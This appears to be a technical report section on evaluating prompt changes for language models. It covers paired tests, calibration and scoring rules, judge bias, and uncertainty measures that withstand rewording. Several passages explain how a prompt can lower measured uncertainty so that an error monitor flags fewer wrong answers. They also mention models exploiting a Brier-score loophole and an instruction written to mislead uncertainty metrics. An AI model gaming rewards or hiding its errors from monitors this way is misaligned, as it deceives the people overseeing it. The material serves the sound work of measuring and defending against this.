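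*White-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, a demonstration of open-source software from the American healthcare company CVS Health, shows developers how to plot accuracy at different confidence thresholds and calculate precision and recall. For a monitor that looks for errors, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags. In the invented example, precision rises from 56% to 67%, but recall falls from 75% to 30%, which would reveal the problem.

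None of these studies or guides documents a live system that let more errors through after a prompt change. A company could easily miss such a failure, because the additional errors would be among the answers its reviewers never see.

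## Testing prompt changes with correctness labels and held-out judgments

A company that reviews only flagged answers can't tell whether a new prompt corrected errors or only kept them from being flagged. A paired test can show which happened. The developer runs the old and new prompts on the same questions and records each answer's confidence and whether it is correct.

### A paired test on 400 questions

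Suppose a developer has 400 questions with known answers and gets these results:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt right** | 260 | 30 |
| **Old prompt wrong** | 32 | 78 |

The old prompt got 290 questions right (72.5%) and the new one 292 (73.0%). Mean entropy fell from 0.60 to 0.35.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether the half-point gain could be luck. It uses only the 62 questions that exactly one prompt got right. If the prompts were equally accurate, each of these would be as likely to favour one prompt as the other. With b questions that only the old prompt got right and c that only the new one did:

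χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (2 − 1)² / 62 = 0.016

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level. Equally accurate prompts would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 32 about 90% of the time, so this split is not evidence of a real gain. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to compare two ways of scoring one model.

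Accuracy may still have changed, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −3.4 to +4.4 percentage points. A developer who could tolerate a loss of at most two points shouldn't adopt the new prompt on this evidence.

The fall in entropy, by contrast, is almost certainly real. If the change per question has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 400 questions has a standard error of 0.025, and the observed fall is ten times that. Entropy can change slightly on every question, whereas correctness changed on only 62. A test that easily detects a change in confidence can therefore be far too small to detect a change in accuracy.

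Splitting the entropy by outcome shows where it fell:

| Outcome | Questions | Entropy, old prompt | Entropy, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under both | 260 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Right only under the old | 30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Right only under the new | 32 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wrong under both | 78 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The 78 questions that stayed wrong account for as much of the total fall in entropy as the 260 that stayed right. Wrong answers averaged 0.45 more entropy than right ones under the old prompt but only 0.21 more under the new one, so errors have also become harder to spot by their entropy.

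Both runs need the same model version and sampling settings. If the temperature is above zero, running the old prompt twice also helps, because some answers will change between runs by chance.

### Real prompt changes

Real prompt changes can also fix some answers while breaking others. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on five benchmarks and counted how many test answers each rewrite fixed or broke. The table shows four of their nine combinations of model and benchmark. The last column gives the result of an exact McNemar test on their counts.

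| Test and model | Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | −2.0 | 1.00 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | +2.0 | 0.34 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +23.8 | 0.01 |
| Protecting privacy, GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 0 | +26.3 | 0.002 |

On the 49 hearsay questions, the number of correct answers changed by one, but 17 answers switched between right and wrong. Accuracy rose in seven of the nine combinations, but only the changes in the last two rows of the table are significant at the 5% level.

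Mitra and Mahmud measured correctness but not confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured both when they removed the request for a confidence score, but compared only averages.

### How many labels a test needs

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the change a developer wants to detect and on how many answers switch. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change of δ at the 5% level, when a share d of answers switch between right and wrong:

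N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

| Change in accuracy | 6% of answers switch | 15.5% switch | 30% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,700 | 12,200 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 3,000 | 5,900 |
| 5 points | 180 | 480 | 930 |

The middle column matches the invented example, where 62 of 400 answers switched. At that switching rate, detecting a true gain of half a percentage point would take about 49,000 questions. A test with 400 questions can reliably detect only changes of about 5.5 points or more.

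*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) introduced the formula and applied it to public rankings of models. By this standard, the tests were too small to support 11 of 40 comparisons on one leaderboard. On another, which uses 12,032 questions, they were too small to support four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten. That number rose to six after Kotawala accounted for the similarity of results on questions about the same subject. The same problem would affect a prompt test with many questions about a single document.

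Pairing still reduces the number of questions needed. In Kotawala's data, testing two models on separate sets of questions instead of the same set would typically have required 2.15 times as many. But a common shortcut for adapting an unpaired calculation to paired data gives about half the number needed, 515 questions instead of 1,028 in one example.

Two hundred questions are enough to show that a model is badly overconfident, but not that a prompt improved accuracy by two points. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 questions from larger sets and recalculated accuracy, ECE and several correlations. About 94% of the results were within 0.10 of the value for the full set.

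Developers can also skip some labelling. If both prompts give the same answer to a question, that answer can't affect the difference in accuracy. If only 100 of 400 answers changed, they can measure the difference by checking those 100 pairs. Measuring calibration and AUROC still requires labels for a random sample of the unchanged answers.

### Which results to report together

A developer should report accuracy, average confidence, calibration and discrimination for both prompts, and count refusals separately. Each number can mislead on its own, as these invented sets of 100 answers show:

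| Answers | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.70 | 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| 50 at 0.90 (45 right), 50 at 0.50 (25 right) | 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.170 | 0.51 |
| The same answers, reported at 0.98 and 0.80 | 70% | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.218 | 0.66 |
| All wrong, at 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the ECE is zero but the AUROC is only 0.5, as in the earlier example where every score was 0.60. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from training a small model with rewards for both correct answers and accurate confidence. The model's ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. It had mostly shifted between a few high confidence values.

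AUROC, in turn, misses the overconfidence in the third row.

### Proper scoring rules

The last two columns of the table are penalties, so lower is better. The Brier score, also used in the training rewards, is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, where c is the confidence. The logarithmic score is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting the true probability of being right gives the lowest expected penalty. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is:

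p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p. A penalty without the squares, 1 − c for a right answer and c for a wrong one, isn't proper. With p = 0.7, it would average 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1, so it would reward exaggeration. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes the common criticism that ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either. In the table, ECE gives no credit for separating the 90% answers from the 50% ones.

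The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 0.999, the Brier penalty barely changes, but the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore better for detecting very confident mistakes, though a few of them, or a few wrong labels, can dominate the average.

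A single Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the third row, 0.048 of the 0.218 comes from miscalibration, and the remaining 0.170 is the same as in the second row. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9 scores 0.09, which is better than any of the 70% rows, even though its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The last row shows that a model can get a perfect Brier score with no right answers, and some of the models trained by Tan, Lin and colleagues exploited this loophole.

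Both rules also require a probability that the answer is correct, so a developer must first use labelled answers to convert entropy or perplexity into one.

### Risk-coverage curves and thresholds

If a company withholds uncertain answers, it also needs to know how many errors remain at each threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

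In the monitoring example from the previous section, the old prompt had a coverage of 73% and a risk of 7%, while the new one had a coverage of 91% and a risk of 15%. We can't tell from these two points whether the new scores rank answers worse. For a fair comparison, we need the risks at the same coverage. If the new prompt raised every score without changing the order or the answers, both points lie on the same risk-coverage curve, and a stricter threshold would restore the old risk. If the new prompt's curve is higher, the ranking or the answers have got worse.

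Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which gives very confident errors a lot of weight. With four answers of which one is wrong, the area is 0.52 if the wrong answer has the highest confidence and 0.06 if it has the lowest. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this excessive. They propose plotting the share of all questions that get a wrong answer past the threshold, and the area under that curve has a simple formula:

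area = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)² / 2

This measure improves if either accuracy or AUROC improves while the other stays the same. Its values for the first two rows of the earlier table are 0.15 and 0.10. The usual area may give confident errors too much weight for some purposes, but a company that mainly fears such errors may want them to count heavily.

After a prompt change, the threshold for accepting answers needs to be checked against correctness labels for answers to the new prompt. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions and small open models, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers. With a new prompt that asked for reasoning, the error rate was 20.3% under the old threshold and 6.7% after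 the threshold was reset. A prompt with more formal wording didn't need a reset, so the size of the problem depends on the change.

Their method calculates an upper limit on the error rate that allows for chance, then picks the most permissive threshold that keeps this limit, rather than just the observed rate, within the target. At a 95% confidence level, a target of 10% would require at least 29 accepted answers with no errors, or 100 with no more than four. They found that a few hundred labels are enough in practice.

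Thresholds for withholding answers usually carry over well to new questions when the prompt stays the same. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set a threshold on one half of a test set and applied it to the other half. The share of answers withheld differed from the intended share by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

### Held-out judgments

A developer who tries many prompts on the same labelled questions will find one that looks good partly by luck. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tries each on 50 questions. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so if the results vary independently, the highest score will be about 82% on average. Sharing questions makes the results correlated, which shrinks the effect without removing it.

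A developer can guard against this with held-out judgments. The developer sets some questions aside, hides their labels from the person or program that tunes the prompt, and uses those questions only to assess the final prompt.

Several experiments show why prompts should be tested on questions that weren't used to choose them. Across 17 rewritten prompts, Mitra and Mahmud measured an average gain of 7.9 points on the questions used to choose between prompts, but only 5.2 points on held-out ones. Three of the 12 rewrites that raised the score on the first set lowered it on the second. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on 24 development questions but were 8.34 points apart on 120 held-out ones. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the scores that guided the search had a median rank correlation of only 0.20 with held-out scores, though the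 chosen prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points.

Held-out tests can also confirm that a gain is real. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks to choose a prompt and 500 tasks on entirely different topics to test it. The average score on the new topics rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a clear gain, though smaller than the one during selection.

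A held-out set becomes less useful each time a developer edits the prompt in response to its score, because some information about the test leaks into the prompt. Mitra and Mahmud tried an extreme version by giving the test questions to the optimiser as feedback. Accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld the questions.

One remedy is to rotate the questions, using each batch for one decision and then moving it to the tuning set. These studies didn't test rotation because they used fixed test sets, though the argument for it is strong. *TextReg* (2026) points out that a tuned prompt may keep working on fresh questions from the same source while getting worse at harder or related tasks, so testing only on those questions can miss the problem.

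The judge should also not know which prompt produced each answer. A judge who knows that an answer came from the "improved" prompt, or who can read the model's stated confidence, may be swayed by the confidence the judgment is supposed to check.

### When the judge is wrong

Another model often has to judge the answers because human judges are slow and expensive, but its verdicts can differ a lot from theirs. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. Some of the disagreement arises because human preferences vary, and agreement is likely to be higher on factual questions with a reference answer.

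Two numbers describe a judge that marks answers as right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that it marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. They determine the accuracy it will report:

reported accuracy = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose two prompts are both 70% accurate, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on the old prompt's answers. The judge marks 69% of them correct. If the new prompt makes wrong answers more convincing and lowers only the specificity, to 0.6, the judge marks 75% of the new answers correct. The new prompt appears six percentage points more accurate, although the two prompts are equally accurate.

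*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating both numbers from answers that people have also labelled, then solving the equation for the true accuracy:

accuracy = (reported accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With separate estimates for each prompt, the correction gives 70% for both. But if the developer reuses the old prompt's estimates, the correction gives 79% for the new prompt, and the false gain grows from six points to nine.

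*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar error with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same estimates widened the gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Two prompts for the same model probably differ less than two models do, but a prompt that changes the style of the answers could cause the same problem.

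### Length bias

Answer length can distort measures of both correctness and confidence. Some automatic scores count the words an answer has in common with a reference answer. One of them, F1, combines the fraction of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" has an F1 of 1, while "The capital of France is Paris" has an F1 of 0.29. At 0.5, a common cutoff, the longer answer counts as wrong.

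Total log-probability also falls as answers get longer. A prompt that asks for brevity could therefore raise both measured accuracy and measured confidence while the model names the same cities as before, and each increase would seem to be evidence that the other was real.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) scored eight uncertainty methods using seven correctness measures, on four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness measure. Using answer length as an uncertainty score did about as well as real methods when correctness depended on words shared with a reference answer, but came last when a model judged correctness.

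They also prove more generally that labelling errors unrelated to the uncertainty score pull the AUROC toward 0.5 but don't favour any method. They show that if the errors and the score both depend on the same thing, such as length, the AUROC is biased, and more data won't correct it.

The model judges agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend model judges, but only after developers compare them with human labels on the specific task. They also warn against using the same model to judge answers and to estimate their uncertainty, because its mistakes could affect both. Scoring an answer only by the share of the reference answer's words it contains would remove the penalty for length, but a model could raise its score by listing several possible answers.

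These experiments compared uncertainty methods rather than prompts. Still, a developer can easily check for length bias by comparing answer lengths under both prompts and having people label some of the longest and shortest answers.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a model judge on all the answers and people on a random sample of them. The sample shows how far off the judge is, and the method corrects the overall result accordingly:

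estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. If they are unrelated, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

A developer can compare two prompts by applying the formula to the difference in score between their answers to each question. Suppose the judge scores the new prompt six points higher on 2,000 questions. On a random 200 of these, the judge scores it five points higher, but people score it only one point higher. With λ = 1, the estimated gain is 1 + (6 − 5) = 2 points.

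The method gets more precision from human labels but still needs them. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of ρ with the human ones, n human labels give at most the precision of about n / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone. For 200 labels, that is about 390 with a correlation of 0.7 but only 220 with 0.3. If answers switch as often as in the first example, the estimated gain of two points would have a standard error of about two points even with a correlation of 0.7, so it could still be due to chance.

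Tests on models are encouraging. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), human-quality labels for 5% of a set of difficult science questions were enough to produce a ranking of models that correlated at 0.77 with the true ranking. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a refined version called PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but it estimated the gap at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its confidence interval didn't include the true value. This happened because the judge was barely better than chance on one model's answers. Fiedler advises making weaker claims in such cases.

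The human-labelled sample also has to be random. A company can't use its reviews of flagged answers, because the judge may make different errors on unreviewed answers. Most versions of the method assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer versions relax this assumption.

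### Gaps in the evidence and practical limits

Researchers have tried paired counts, held-out questions and threshold resets on actual prompt changes. They have tested judge corrections and prediction-powered inference mainly on comparisons between models. The case for rotating the test questions and hiding the prompt from the judge rests on general arguments. None of these experiments combined paired confidence scores with held-out labels to check whether a prompt chosen for low uncertainty gave better answers, although that is the test a developer would need.

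Some tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, have no clear right answer. Careful people may disagree about how to judge an answer, and a single label hides this. A developer can have several people judge each answer and report how often they agree, or break the answer into factual claims and check each one. Both methods cost more, and checking claims doesn't show whether the advice was good.

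Correct answers can also change, as in the prime minister example, and so can users' questions and commercial models. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of toxicity detection in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse after companies updated their online models. If a developer compares a new prompt's results with results the old prompt produced several months ago, a model update could explain the difference, so the developer has to run both prompts again.

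## Uncertainty measures designed to withstand prompt changes

Live traffic has no correctness labels, so several research groups have looked for uncertainty metrics that are less sensitive to wording or sampling.

### Averaging over paraphrases

The right answer to a question depends on its meaning, not its wording. A model that responded only to meaning would give the same spread of answers to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat any difference as a generalisation error, in which the model has learned too much about particular strings of words. Its uncertainty under one phrasing is then a poor guide to its uncertainty about the question.

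Their remedy is to paraphrase the question several times, sample a few answers to each version, and measure the uncertainty of all the answers together. They also split the total into a part due to sampling and a part due to wording:

total variance = average variance within each phrasing + variance between the phrasings' averages

Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia, and we count "Canberra" as 1 and "Sydney" as 0. If it always answers "Canberra" to one phrasing and "Sydney" to another, the variance is 0 within each phrasing and 0.25 between them. If it gives each answer half the time under both phrasings, the variance is 0.25 within each phrasing and 0 between them. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases, but in the first case, someone who tried only one phrasing would measure no uncertainty.

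Real answers are text, so Cox and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers that have similar meanings, and add up the variances. The table shows the AUROC of the total variance on 1,000 questions per set. Both columns use twelve sampled answers per question.

| Model and questions | Twelve answers to one phrasing | Two answers to each of six phrasings |
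|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

Cox and colleagues describe these gains as better calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking.

Paraphrasing helped the chat models but did almost nothing for the base model, which suggests that the later training made Llama 2 more sensitive to wording. With two phrasings and six answers to each, wording accounted for 38% of the variance in the chat version's TriviaQA answers and 34% in the base version's. Cox and colleagues estimate that random variation alone would produce about 17% in a model unaffected by wording.

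Adding a new phrasing helped more than sampling another answer to the same one. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one answer to each of six phrasings gave an AUROC of 0.849, higher than twelve answers to one phrasing, without reducing accuracy. Raising the temperature also improved AUROC, but it made the answers less accurate.

Averaging over paraphrases makes the metric harder to manipulate, because the total variance can't be lower than the average variance within the phrasings. One phrasing that happens to make the model certain therefore lowers the metric much less than it would if used alone. But the paraphrases change only the question. If a developer puts the same preamble in front of every paraphrase, and the preamble makes the model certain of the same wrong answer each time, the variance within and between phrasings falls to zero. Cox and colleagues varied the wording to measure uncertainty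 and didn't test a prompt meant to lower it.

### Testing whether confidence survives rewording

*Calibration Is Not Enough* offers a way to test confidence methods directly. It has three criteria:

- **Robustness:** confidence stays the same when the prompt changes but the answer's meaning doesn't.
- **Stability:** confidence stays the same when the model expresses one answer in different words.
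- **Sensitivity:** confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes.

Robustness comes from the standard deviation of the confidence scores that one question receives under different prompts:

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation across prompts

The researchers tested ten confidence methods on 11 models. They wrote ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", without changing the question. They compared only the prompts that produced the same answer as the default prompt, so robustness is a fairly direct measure of how much rewording changes confidence while correctness stays the same.

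The table gives averages for five of the methods on TriviaQA, including two probes of the model's internal activity.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is true | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
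| Probe on the question only | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Probe on the answer's last token | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence was the most robust of the five methods and the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Robustness alone isn't worth much, since a method that always reports 0.9 would get a perfect robustness score of 1. A method can also have good calibration and AUROC while ignoring the answer. In a simulation, a score that reflected only the difficulty of each question had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of 0.

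A robustness of 0.95 also allows a developer to raise confidence by choosing a favourable prompt. If nine prompts give an answer a confidence of 0.60 and the tenth gives it 0.77, the standard deviation is about 0.05. A developer who keeps the tenth prompt raises confidence by 17 percentage points without changing the answer.

Changing the prompt can shift a model's stated confidence far more in individual cases than on average. When a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model named the element with the symbol Ti, its stated confidence was 1 under five of the prompts and 0 under the other five.

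The ten instructions were also quite alike, because all of them asked for a concise answer. Kim and Kang found that adding or removing such a request can greatly change token probabilities, so the 0.95 for token probabilities probably overstates how well they withstand prompt changes in general. The researchers left out methods based on repeated sampling because the criteria already require several samples.

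### Why the confidence question matters more than the answer prompt

To get a stated confidence, the researchers prompted the model for an answer, then asked in a second prompt how likely that answer was to be correct. Averaged over four question sets, robustness was 0.986 when they reworded only the answer prompt and 0.913 when they reworded only the confidence prompt. The corresponding standard deviations were 0.014 and 0.087, so confidence varied about six times as much when they reworded the confidence prompt.

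Their explanation is that rewording the answer prompt usually leaves the answer unchanged, so the model sees almost the same text before the confidence question. Rewording the confidence question changes the instructions for reporting confidence. The seven versions used different scales (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or a percentage) and different key words (probability, confidence or certainty), and two of them offered a list of 13 phrases. Some of the variation must come from converting phrases into numbers. For example, "Almost Certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that would otherwise report 1 is scored 0.05 lower.

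The model answers before it receives the confidence question, so the wording of that question cannot make the answer more correct. Choosing the wording with the highest average confidence only raises the measured confidence.

### Aiming at expected accuracy

Calibration tests usually compare a confidence score with whether one particular answer was right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* proposes comparing the score with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of its answers that would be right if it were asked many times. The researchers use the term "capability calibration" for agreement between the two, and they estimate expected accuracy from 100 answers per question.

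If a model is right in 70% of attempts, a confidence of 0.7 is perfect under capability calibration. The same confidence has an average Brier penalty of 0.21 when judged against single answers, because each answer is either right or wrong. Capability calibration leaves out this unavoidable penalty.

By definition, a prompt can't change expected accuracy without changing how often the model is right. But measuring expected accuracy requires labels, which a live system doesn't have. It has to estimate expected accuracy instead, and a prompt can still affect the estimate. The researchers compared several estimators, including stated confidence and a probe applied at the end of the question, before the model answers. The table shows their Brier scores on TriviaQA at three temperatures (lower is better).

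| Model and estimator | Recommended temperature | Half of it | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, probe | 0.110 | 0.119 | 0.132 |
| Olmo-3-7B, stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.295 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 0.103 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence | 0.120 | 0.163 | 0.186 |

The researchers conclude that capability calibration carries over between temperatures. The order of the estimators mostly stayed the same, and average accuracy hardly changed (65.1%, 66.3% and 65.7% for gpt-oss-20b), but every error in the table grew as the temperature fell, by more than half in the last row. This is probably because a low temperature pushes the expected accuracy on each question towards 0 or 1. An estimate of 0.7 that was right at a higher temperature is then too low for some questions and too high for others, even if the average doesn't change.

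The only prompt change the researchers tested was adding worked examples. Another limit is that the probe's only input is the question, so it gives every answer to that question the same confidence. It could help decide which questions to send to a stronger model, but it can't tell a good answer to a question from a bad one.

### Agreement among repeated answers

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by asking a model the same question five times at a temperature of 0.7 and computing the entropy of the distribution of final answers. This measure, called answer instability, requires no probabilities from the model. It equals the count-based version of semantic entropy when answers are numbers, option letters or pass/fail.

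They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 130 prompts each, taking the most common answer as the model's answer:

| Five answers | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Not all the same | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Disagreement was a strong sign of error, but 40 of the 101 errors were unanimous and so got the best possible score. The AUROC was 0.963 on tasks with a formatting rule, such as listing three colours as JSON, but only 0.656 on multiple-choice questions.

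Arana and colleagues also report that retrying only the prompts whose answers disagreed, this time asking for step-by-step reasoning, raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. That is hard to believe, because it means 480 of 520 answers were correct, which is possible only if all 99 retried answers were correct. Retrying every prompt this way gave 100% accuracy, even though GPT-4o-mini had started at 60% on the multiple-choice questions. They may have scored the retries incorrectly.

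A prompt could easily lower answer instability without making the answers more correct. Suppose a model is guessing among four options, and a developer adds "If unsure, choose A" to the prompt. If the model answers each question five times, its five guesses will now all be A and their entropy will fall to zero, but it will still be right only about a quarter of the time. Arana and colleagues didn't vary their prompts in this way.

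The best evidence for agreement between responses as an uncertainty measure comes from long scientific answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four uncertainty measures on the same 685,000 responses from 12 open models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on graduate-level science. The only well-calibrated measure was the share of ten responses that reached the same final answer.

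The other three methods failed in different ways. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values. When Müller and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true, many gave "true" a probability near 1 almost regardless of whether the answer was correct. The last method multiplied the confidences of all the tokens, which can't work for long texts because a thousand tokens at 0.99 each give a product of about 0.00004.

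On the multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, and Müller and colleagues measured calibration on those verdicts. Three options in four are wrong, so "incorrect" is usually the right verdict, and good calibration on verdicts doesn't guarantee good calibration on the final choice. The arithmetic questions don't have this problem, and agreement was well calibrated on them too.

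Müller and colleagues say that shared errors, ambiguous questions and mistakes in grouping the answers could undermine agreement. They found no sign that any of these was a systematic problem in their tests. But they kept the temperature and other decoding settings fixed and left the effects of prompting strategies to future work, so good calibration under their prompts may not carry over to other prompts.

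### The first token of the answer

Perplexity falls when predictable words surround an answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, avoid this dilution by looking only at the first token of the answer. They take the 100 most likely candidates for that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute:

first-token confidence = 1 − entropy / log 100

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It isn't the probability of being right, since a 50/50 split between two tokens still scores 0.85.

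On TriviaQA and PopQA, with three models of seven or eight billion parameters, Gabriel and Wang's method had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. Its lead over agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches agreement. Their method needs much less computation because it uses one answer instead of eleven.

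They also checked whether the score only measured answer length. Longer answers had slightly lower scores, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.25. Wrong answers tend to be longer, and after controlling for this, the correlations almost vanished on PopQA. On TriviaQA, the correlation was still about −0.18 for two of the models.

The score is useful only if the first token is part of the answer. Gabriel and Wang told the models to use as few words as possible, and their software skips only punctuation, spaces and labels such as "Answer:". If a different prompt led a model to write "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the score would measure the model's confidence in the word "The". Suppose three cities have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.80. If the model instead opens with "The" at a probability of 0.99, the score rises to about 0.99, even if the model is just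 as unsure of the city. Better software could find the first token of the city's name, but a prompt that made the model certain of the wrong city would still raise the score. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that their score can't reliably catch confident falsehoods, and they used only one answering prompt.

### Ordinary rewording and deliberate pressure

A metric that survives small changes of wording may still give way when someone looks for a prompt that defeats it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested both situations. They ran 19 uncertainty methods on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, with trivia questions and school mathematics problems, and made three kinds of change:

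- They introduced one or two typing errors into the question.
- They put three earlier questions and answers in front of it.
- They added an instruction meant to mislead the metrics. Llama's began "Be confident in your responses. Avoid hesitation or uncertainty." For GPT-4o-mini, they found a similar instruction by automated search.

Typing errors and earlier conversation did little harm to most methods. The confidence instruction made the rankings worse on several datasets, and in GPT-4o-mini it harmed methods based on token probabilities most. Methods that compare several sampled answers were less affected. Comparing samples also helped somewhat in the tests of reasoning prompts described earlier.

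Bakman and colleagues judged the methods by the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures only ranking, so an instruction that raised every confidence score equally would not affect the result. The instruction they used may also have changed some of the answers. The experiment therefore shows that a hostile prompt can make uncertainty less informative, but not how much it can lower uncertainty without changing the answers.

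None of these studies used an optimiser to make wrong answers look certain under paraphrase averaging, answer instability or first-token confidence. Obadinma and Zhu attacked stated confidence, but their attacks lowered it. Paraphrase averaging and answer agreement would probably be harder to defeat than a single token probability, because an attacker has to make many separate answers agree. Harmless preambles produced near-zero semantic entropy for J.K. Rowling, which suggests that a prompt can do this on at least some questions.
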